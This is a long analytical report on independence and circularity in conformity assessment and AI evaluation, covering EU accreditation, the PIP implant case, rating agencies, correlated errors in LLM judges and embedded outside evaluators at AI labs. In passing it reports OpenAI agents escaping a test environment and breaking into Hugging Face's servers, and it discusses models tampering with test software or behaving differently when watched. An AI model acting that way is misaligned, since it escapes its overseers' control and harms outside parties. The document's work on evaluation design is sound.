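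This is arguably circular. Trust in Portugal's accreditation body may depend on evaluators from Austria and Poland. Trust in those evaluators depends on other evaluations, and that chain may eventually lead back to Portugal. There is no higher accreditation body outside the group. Evaluators also know that their own organisations will be evaluated, which may discourage severe criticism. The presumption then requires outsiders to accept the group's agreement as a legal fact.

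One argument against calling this circular is that evaluators watch the accreditation body's staff at work, read its files and compare its practice with a published international standard. If they see staff accredit a laboratory without checking its equipment, that is evidence even to someone who doubts the evaluators' employer. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which they measure the same sample and compare their results with a reference value. A laboratory that reports twice the true amount of lead fails, whatever certificates it holds. The accreditation bodies' legal authority also comes from outside their group, because each state appoints and must monitor its own body, and the Commission oversees the peer evaluation system.

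The argument that the system is circular is weaker for established kinds of measurement. Evaluators do assess one another in circles, as the two laboratories did when they checked each other's scales, but many of their findings rest on observations and reference values. The system would become circular if evaluators stopped making their own observations and relied on one another's reputations instead.

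The critics' argument is stronger for AI because there is no official standard for measuring whether a system is "robust" or "fair". Levy and Perl's complaint about unmeasured risk applies to anyone checking an AI assessor's work. Accreditation bodies could agree that an assessor follows a good procedure without being able to tell whether its conclusions are correct.

### The PIP breast implants

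The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had filled implants with industrial silicone. PIP had hidden this from the auditors, who gave notice of their visits. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

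TÜV Rheinland's task was to audit PIP's quality system, the procedures by which the company controlled its own production. Schmitt argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. The European Court of Justice (2017) held that the EU's medical devices directive did not generally require notified bodies, such as TÜV Rheinland, to make unannounced inspections or examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. However, a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take the steps needed to meet its obligations, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* explains.

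The second part of the ruling limits how far a notified body could rely on the manufacturer, but it has the same weakness as a screening assessment. The auditor was most likely to find grounds for suspicion in the invoices and the silicone, but it had no general duty to examine them until it was already suspicious.

*Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the European Court of Justice (ECJ) found that notified bodies' work is meant to protect the people who eventually use medical devices, but left national courts to decide when a negligent body must compensate them. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) went further than the judgment by reporting that TÜV Rheinland was not responsible. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland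 negligent in a separate case.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of what the manufacturer produces. These checks give them evidence beyond what the manufacturer chooses to show them. For providers on the notified-body route, the AI Act requires regular audits of the quality system and allows further tests of the AI system, but it has no equivalent rule on unannounced visits.

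### Credit rating agencies and official recognition

American financial regulation shows how official recognition can sustain itself. Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, began letting brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized" agency. Other regulators and lawmakers then used the same term in rules for banks, insurers and investment funds.

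For decades the SEC had no formal definition of a recognised rating agency. Its staff recognised agencies one by one, giving most weight to whether the main users of ratings in the United States already considered an agency's ratings credible and reliable. But investors who needed a rating to satisfy a regulator had little reason to buy one from an unrecognised agency. A new agency therefore needed recognition to achieve the wide use that recognition depended on.

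The same rule that left newcomers in a deadlock helped the established agencies. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were already recognized, which kept their ratings in demand, and that demand served as evidence that they deserved recognition. Some of the demand reflected real confidence, since investors had used ratings long before 1975. But the SEC couldn't tell from market use alone how much came from confidence and how much from its own rules.

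Congress changed the entry rule in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. Agencies could now apply for registration by disclosing their methods, conflicts of interest and past performance. Most new applicants also needed statements from at least ten large institutional investors that had used their ratings for three years. Finding ten such customers is far easier than gaining national acceptance, and those customers might value an agency's research even if its ratings had no regulatory use. The number of recognised agencies rose from five to ten within two years. The Act also barred the SEC from regulating how agencies arrived at their ratings.

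It came too late to prevent the failures of the financial crisis, when rating agencies downgraded many mortgage securities they had given their highest ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then addressed the other half of the circle by requiring federal agencies to remove their reliance on credit ratings from their rules and adopt other measures of creditworthiness. The SEC took ratings out of its 1975 capital rule in 2013. Dodd-Frank also let the SEC suspend a rating agency's registration for a class of securities, taking into account whether its ratings had been inaccurate over a sustained period. Borrowers' defaults provide evidence of inaccuracy that doesn't depend on the rating agency's reputation.

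The reforms made recognition less circular, but the three largest agencies still issued more than nine in ten ratings a decade later. State insurance regulators, whom the 2010 Act didn't bind, continued to use ratings, and ratings also remained in many private contracts.

### The deadlock in the AI Act

KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* sets out the AI Act's original timetable, in which the rules on notified bodies applied before the main duties for high-risk systems. Assessment bodies were supposed to be ready when those duties began on 2 August 2026. But Member States were late in setting up the authorities that designate these bodies, and the standards organisations were late with the harmonised standards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) responded to both delays.

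Providers of biometric systems were in the worst position. They couldn't assess themselves without a standard, so they had to use a notified body, and there might be none to use if no authority existed to designate one. The late standards therefore increased the need for assessors just when assessors were hard to find. There was probably a commercial circular dependence too, since a testing company has little reason to hire AI specialists before it has customers, and customers can't apply until a designated body exists.

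Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems could still assess themselves without a harmonised standard, so the deadlock was narrower than the general talk of delay suggests. Without a presumption of conformity, these providers would have had to show directly that they met each requirement, which is expensive and uncertain.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be in place before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Commission therefore proposed to start the duties after it had confirmed that this support was ready, and by a set date at the latest. Parliament approved an amended text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised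 rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The final law sets fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the dates don't depend on the publication of standards. Fixed dates were a better choice than the Commission's proposal to start the duties once standards were ready, which could have let companies that help write the standards gain time by working slowly. The rules on presumption still apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in the European Union's *Article 40*, so companies can prepare before the duties bind them.

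The amendments also make it easier to become a notified body. An organisation already designated under another product law can reuse its documents and, where that law allows, submit a single application for both designations. Some existing bodies can meanwhile assess AI in the products they already cover, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence under the older law. This breaks the deadlock by relying on the earlier check, with the usual risk that skill in assessing lifts or implants doesn't extend to AI. According to the law's explanatory text, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for these products begin. The binding article, however, sets only a deadline of 28 January 2028 for the bodies to apply for full designation.

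Despite the later dates, biometric providers will still need notified bodies in December 2027 if the standards are late again. Article 41 allows but does not require the Commission to write common specifications, with the same presumption of conformity, if the standards organisations miss their deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels has only gained time. This criticism is fair for the substance of the high-risk duties, which Raposo considers excessive and the amendments mostly leave in place. But it undervalues the changes to designation. The law also kept a simplified register of systems exempted under Article 6(3), which the Commission had wanted to drop.

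The extra time allows more systems to avoid the duties. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Union explains in the law's recitals that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that sells its first recruitment system to a private employer in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model without a conformity assessment, while a competitor that enters the market in January 2028 needs one.

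## What makes a check independent

A company can hire an outside assessor with no stake in its success and still learn little. The assessor might use the same faulty software as the company, see only the files the company selects, or need permission to publish a bad result. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others.

### Five kinds of independence

People who call a check independent may mean any of five things:

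- Independence of error means that a checker is no more likely to miss a flaw because the developer or another checker has missed it.
- Independence of information means that a checker can get evidence that the developer hasn't selected.
- Independence of money means that a checker's income depends neither on the developer nor on the result.
- Independence of authority means that someone other than the developer decides what follows from a bad result, such as whether to stop a release.
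- Freedom to publish means that a checker can make its findings public without the developer's consent.

A check can have some of the properties that make it independent and lack others. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body in the breast implant case, had authority because the manufacturer, PIP, needed its certificate to sell implants in Europe. But PIP was also its customer and knew in advance when the auditors would visit. A university group that tests a public chatbot with its own grant is financially independent and can publish what it likes, but it can't see how the company trained the model or delay the next model's release. A company's own safety team knows more than any outsider, but the company pays the team, decides what to do about its findings and controls what it publishes.

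Financially independent evaluators can still make the same mistakes. Two charities with different donors may have no reason to flatter the developer, but if both use the same model to grade answers, they will share that model's errors.

A check can also become circular when the assessor has no independent information. Suppose an assessor reads the incident files a developer supplies and concludes that the developer reports incidents honestly. That conclusion depends on the files being complete. If the only reason to think they are complete is that the developer is honest, the assessor has assumed what the check was meant to test.

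### The mathematics of shared error

If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws, they will both miss just 1% (10% × 10%) only if the flaws that one misses are no harder than average for the other.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens otherwise in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They wanted to know how often two separately written programs would fail on the same input, but their formula also applies to two people or programs looking for flaws in an AI system. Let q(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen checker misses flaw x. Two checkers who work without any contact both miss that flaw with probability q(x)². Averaging over all flaws gives

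P(both miss) = E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

Here E[q] is the average miss rate, and Var(q), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between flaws. In each row of the table, a single checker misses 10% of flaws on average.

| How hard the flaws are to find | Variance | Two checkers both miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth are missed 55% of the time, the rest 5% | 0.0225 | 3.25% | About 1.7% |
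| A tenth are always missed, the rest never | 0.09 | 10% | 10% |

In the bottom row, every checker misses the same tenth of flaws, so a second or third checker adds nothing. This can happen even if the checkers never spoke to each other or copied anything. Keeping them apart prevents them from influencing each other, but it doesn't make hard flaws easier to find.

In the earlier example of 1,000 systems, 10 of the 100 unsafe ones passed a sound test. If a second test has the same error rate and all unsafe systems are equally hard to catch, only one of those ten should pass it. If the ten passed because of a fault that neither test can detect, all of them will pass the second test too. An assessor who knows only each test's average error rate can't tell which case applies. Planting known flaws and counting how many both tests miss would help, but only for the kinds of flaw that someone has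 thought to plant.

Variance can't be negative, so in this model two checkers never do better on average than simple multiplication predicts. Littlewood and Miller (1989) showed in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* that deliberately different methods can. If method A misses flaw x with probability q_A(x) and method B misses it with probability q_B(x), then

P(both miss) = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

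The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same flaws, and negative if the flaws one method is more likely to miss are those the other is less likely to miss. Suppose engineers check the test software T by reading its code and by running it on marked transcripts. Reading catches every fault in rarely used code but misses 20% of the faults that depend on unusual wording. Running the software does the reverse. If the two types of fault are equally common, each method misses 10% of faults overall, but together they catch every fault. The covariance is −0.01, which cancels the 1% given by multiplying the two miss rates.

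A company gains more from a second method with different blind spots than from a second team using the first method. It still has to show that the blind spots differ, because methods that look different may fail on the same cases.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Safety engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program and the programs voted, the others would outvote any one team's mistake. This assumes that separate teams make separate mistakes, an assumption Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

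Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. This was far more than independent failures would produce by chance, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independence by a very wide margin.

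Some of the shared failures involved programs from different universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them. Several programmers had trouble with the same geometry. For example, some compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Part of the problem was inherently hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

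The experiment used students and a single task, so its numbers don't carry over to professional assessors. Most failures affected only one program, so a second program could still be useful. But the fact that people worked separately doesn't show that they make different errors, so a regulator that counts how many organisations have approved a model can't assume that each approval is an independent check.

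### When language models judge other models

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share blind spots. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models, two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time.

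Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may reflect mistakes in the tests, because two models that both give the right answer will both be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

Shared errors can have a large effect on grading. Suppose a model and its judge each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, 15 of them the same questions, and they give the same wrong answer to 9 of those 15. If the judge marks by its own answers, it accepts those 9 wrong answers and rejects the model's correct answers to the 5 questions that only the judge got wrong. The model then scores 84 instead of 80. The nine accepted errors are more serious than the four extra points, because running the same judge again wouldn't reveal those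 errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias, in which judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. A developer that switches to a more capable judge may therefore catch more flaws overall but have a judge whose errors are less independent of those of the model it checks.

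A model acting as a judge can also favour models trained on its own text or on text from a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on text that a larger model had written, then had larger models compare the small models' outputs. They measured how far a judge raised a small model's win rate above the average across judges. In one set of comparisons, the increase was about 24% when the judge itself had written the training text, about 9% when a closely related model had written it, and about 3% when a more distant member of the same model family had.

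A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. The stronger models mostly preferred their own answers when those answers were correct. When their answers were wrong, they sometimes still preferred them to correct ones, but did so less when they reasoned at length before judging. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings for comparison and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs and those of other models in their families. All these models are now old, so the sizes of the effects may have changed.

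The two audits in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one judged by Opus 4.6 and the other by Mythos Preview itself, showed no sign of self-preference. But comparing them can't reveal a preference both judges share. If every Claude model were slightly lenient towards Claude models, the two audits would still agree. Using a judge from another company would test for that, but people would still need to mark some cases, because capable models from different companies share errors too.

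People who check AI developers increasingly face the problem that their tools may share the flaws of the models they are checking. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, investigated. They had two days at OpenAI's offices at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. The investigators didn't work for OpenAI, but the independence of their findings also depended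 on whether the agents they used had the same blind spots as the models under investigation.

### METR inside Anthropic

The embedded evaluators of late 2026 were meant to give outsiders better information. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share it when the stakes justify it.

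Anthropic staff can talk to the six assessors as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risk. This matters more than the computers, because an assessor who can only request documents has to know what to ask for, while an engineer in conversation may mention a problem the assessor had never heard of.

The company can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR had already used a similar right in March 2026, when it assessed the five redactions in its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It concluded that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding. It also corrected the labels on two of the redactions, noting for example that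 one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive.

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators weaker terms than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, is at the bottom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but receive less information than METR.

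METR is mostly independent of AI companies financially. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses a large amount of free computing on the companies' models for its research, engineering and evaluations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged in one report that this free computing and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies". The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic engaged as an evaluator in September, has a more direct conflict of interest because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses.

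Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic names four conditions for an outside evaluator of frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Authority to decide isn't one of them. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR can only report.

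A separate METR investigation illustrates the gap. In November METR estimated from about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the results as a sign that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress. The range is wide enough to allow another view, but Anthropic decides which one takes effect. Sam McCandlish, who answered for the company, is its Responsible Scaling Officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and so is one of the two people who make its deployment decisions.

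The same report shows how redaction can weaken a finding that a company doesn't dispute. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reasons were commercial sensitivity and the risk of showing competitors how to progress faster. Both are plausible, but METR said the removed material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers therefore have METR's judgement without much of its evidence, and a second evaluator can't repeat the analysis to check for mistakes.

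Secrecy can also weaken the evaluator's own thinking. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes months in which only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the information behind its Frontier Risk Report. When more colleagues saw it, they raised many considerations the group had missed. The embedded team at Anthropic works under similar restrictions, since even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

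### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The 16 November agreements are narrower. The table includes METR's agreement with Anthropic for comparison.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or, usually, model architecture | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
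| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI authorises | Redactions of confidential material, including evidence; special rules for what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run | That run only | OpenAI's general terms |
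| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Selected models, documents and researchers | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can also ask for a delay in publication. None of the announced terms lets an assessor stop a release. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and considers such checks an evaluator's main job.

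The agreements have strengths. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and it can't demand a redaction for that reason alone. Apollo may explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Within the chosen training run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. Transluce's task is especially relevant to circular dependence, because Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is aligned. In a second stage, planned for early 2027, Transluce would also see how OpenAI uses the results in release decisions.

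The rules on Apollo's conversations with employees are a more serious restriction. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it by other means. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, but if those records lay outside its agreed access, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee without prior approval approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This might well deter an engineer with bad news about a manager from approaching them.

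Payment varies as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* sets out a general policy of offering outside assessors direct payment or free use of the company's models, with no payment depending on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but assessors may still hope for further work. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests some willingness to turn down money. Goodfire's assignment still resembles contract work, as thezvi points out. An assessor that helps to repair a model will also find it harder to judge the repair later.

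A company can also limit how much time an evaluator has. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release and received four, NPR reports. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests, knowing that this made the check weaker, and published the reason. But someone who saw only that an outside organisation had tested the model wouldn't know that the check was weaker.

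### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access to staff is useful only if staff feel free to talk. About six weeks before the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's one stated reason for the firing was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, and that the company gave it only verbally, without details of what was said or when. The post added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni reported being told that the company had lost trust because of too much contact with outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment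 to safety*, 2026). In an open letter, the three researchers said that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said that Wang once opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to an executive (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

OpenAI said an investigation found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it forgives mistakes made in good faith, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

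The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety, and it may have good reasons not to publish its investigation. But the effect on other employees is the same whichever account is true. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't judge how much is safe to tell an assessor, so the careful choice is to say less. The three warned of this in their letter.

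They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. However, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was smaller than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. All three former employees criticised the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

### What independence costs

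Companies have a serious argument against requiring assessors to be completely independent. The people best able to find a flaw in a frontier model need its training data, its code and long conversations with the engineers who built it. A developer will give this access only to people it trusts to keep secrets, so an organisation that refuses every tie to developers may never learn how their systems work. A person close to the negotiations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. A rule that assessors may publish everything could therefore lead companies to show them less.

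This is a good argument for some confidentiality, but it doesn't justify the other forms of dependence. METR has deeper access at Anthropic than any other outside evaluator, yet it takes no payment from the company, which can't veto its reports. So a developer can share its most sensitive material without paying the assessor or controlling the conclusions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo also distinguish confidential facts from unfavourable ones, although OpenAI initially decides which are which.

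An investor writing in Financial Express sensibly suggests letting the company correct errors of fact, add evidence and identify details that would create a security risk, while the evaluator keeps control of its technical conclusions. If the two disagree about a dangerous detail, an independent reviewer with security expertise could decide whether to withhold it, and the public version of the report would still record the conclusion and the disagreement. The company would have to trust one more person with its secrets, but that is a small addition to a team of six.

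An assessor does not have to be independent in every way. An embedded team can look for flaws that only show in training records, while an outside group without that access tests the released model using its own questions and human markers. By Littlewood and Miller's reasoning, the two are most useful together if each tends to catch what the other misses. If both use the same model to read transcripts or mark answers, they may lose much of that benefit.

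The hardest part of the objection to answer is that evaluators' access depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. METR's record is some evidence that an evaluator can resist this pressure, because METR called Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate in May and received deeper access in October. A newer organisation with fewer donors and no reputation would risk more by publishing such a criticism.

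## Designs that remove circular dependence

A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill, but an evaluator with that right could still reason in a circle. To remove the circle, at least one finding in it needs enough support from outside. A developer can do part of this alone by changing when it builds its tests and what it records. Other designs need an authority to choose the assessor, pay it or repeat some of its work.

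### Freezing the test software

In the running example, the easiest dependence to remove is the test software T's reliance on the internal-use review I. The company finishes T before any version of the new model can edit it, saves a copy, and gives an outside organisation the copy's cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. When the release evaluation begins, the outside organisation calculates T's hash again. If the two hashes match, the new model hasn't changed the software, whether or not the reviewers were right to trust the model.

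A strict freeze makes test software harder to fix when it breaks, often because a new model does something the software's developers didn't expect. Under such a freeze, Anthropic would have had to debug its evaluations without Opus 4.6, and perhaps release the model later.

A looser rule would allow repairs but check their effects. The company runs the frozen and repaired versions on the same stored transcripts, and people explain every difference in the scores. If the repair changes 37 of 2,000 scores, an engineer can read those 37 transcripts in a day or two. The stored transcripts should include some from the new model, since a planted fault might affect only that model's scores.

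Freezing leaves two weaknesses. An older model may have helped write the frozen version, so T may now rely on that older model, which needs evidence of its own. The hash also covers the software only up to the start of the test, so a model that works as an agent, running programs and changing files, might interfere during the test.

### A second compiler

Programmers have an exact solution to a similar problem. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained how someone could corrupt a compiler without leaving a trace in its source code. The attacker makes two changes to the compiler's machine code. The first makes the compiler add a secret password when it translates the program that checks passwords. The second makes it add both changes to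 the new compiler when it translates its own source code.

Inspecting the source code reveals nothing wrong, and rebuilding the compiler from that clean source with the corrupted compiler produces another corrupted compiler. A clean compiler also reproduces itself, so a successful rebuild can't be used to determine whether the compiler is clean. Both versions are fixed points in the sense used earlier.

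David A. Wheeler's answer, called diverse double-compiling, brings in a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and B an unrelated compiler for the same programming language. The check has four steps:

1. Compile s with A and confirm that the result is identical to A.
2. Compile s with B, which gives a new compiler, A1.
3. Compile s with A1, which gives A2.
4. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit.

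A1 looks quite different from A because B generates machine code differently. But if B translated s correctly, A1 does what s instructs, and so does A if it is clean. Two programs that follow the same instructions on the same input produce the same output, so A2 should be identical to A. If A is corrupted, its alterations could not have entered A2, so the comparison reveals a difference.

Wheeler proved this formally in a 2009 doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and tried it on real compilers. In one trial, he checked GCC, a widely used free compiler, against an Intel compiler. In another, he detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

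The method works even if B is slow or contains other malicious code, provided that B translates s correctly and doesn't carry the same attack as A. An ordinary bug in B will usually cause a mismatch, which wastes time but doesn't give false reassurance. Compilation must also be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output. A match proves only that A corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source and decide whether it is harmless.

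A developer can apply Wheeler's check directly to the machine code of its test software. It can apply the idea more loosely to scoring by having a second team write a scoring program from the written rules, without seeing the first program or using the model, and then running both programs on the same transcripts. This version is weaker because separate teams can make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, and the programs would then agree despite the error.

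Nobody can check the model itself this way, because no source code determines its behaviour line by line. A second training run with different methods would also produce a different model, even if both were safe.

### Outside re-runs and unseen tests

An outsider can also repeat part of the evaluation. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the outsider compares rates instead of looking for an exact match. Suppose a company reports that its model gave harmful answers to 2% of 5,000 questions, and an outsider re-runs a random 500 of them. About 10 harmful answers would be expected. Finding 25 would be very strong evidence that something was wrong with the first result or that the two set-ups differed. But chance alone gives 14 or more about one time in seven, so a result of 14 would mean little.

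A re-run reduces reliance on the company's own record of what happened if the outsider chooses the sample and controls the computers. It doesn't correct faults in the questions, because both runs use the same ones. It can also be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, so their check still relied partly on the developer's technology.

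In an unseen test, an outside body writes the questions and keeps them secret until the evaluation, so neither the engineers nor the training process can adapt the model to them. If a model behaves well on 95% of familiar questions but on only 81% of new ones of the same kind and difficulty, its good record on the familiar ones is probably due in part to practice.

Secret tests become less useful once the developer sees the questions, which may happen the first time anyone uses them if the model runs on the developer's own computers. Secrecy also means that fewer people can find mistakes in the answer key, so the outside body needs its own reviewers. A model may still recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen that particular test. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluations may then measure how a model behaves when it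 is being watched. Secrecy also doesn't ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test, which Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR is very hard to do.

### Expiry dates and records of reliance

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also argue that even a flawless test before release covers only a single moment, because people later use the system in ways nobody foresaw. This is one reason for certificates to expire. Expiry can also interrupt self-validation, because the company has to justify the approval again once it lapses.

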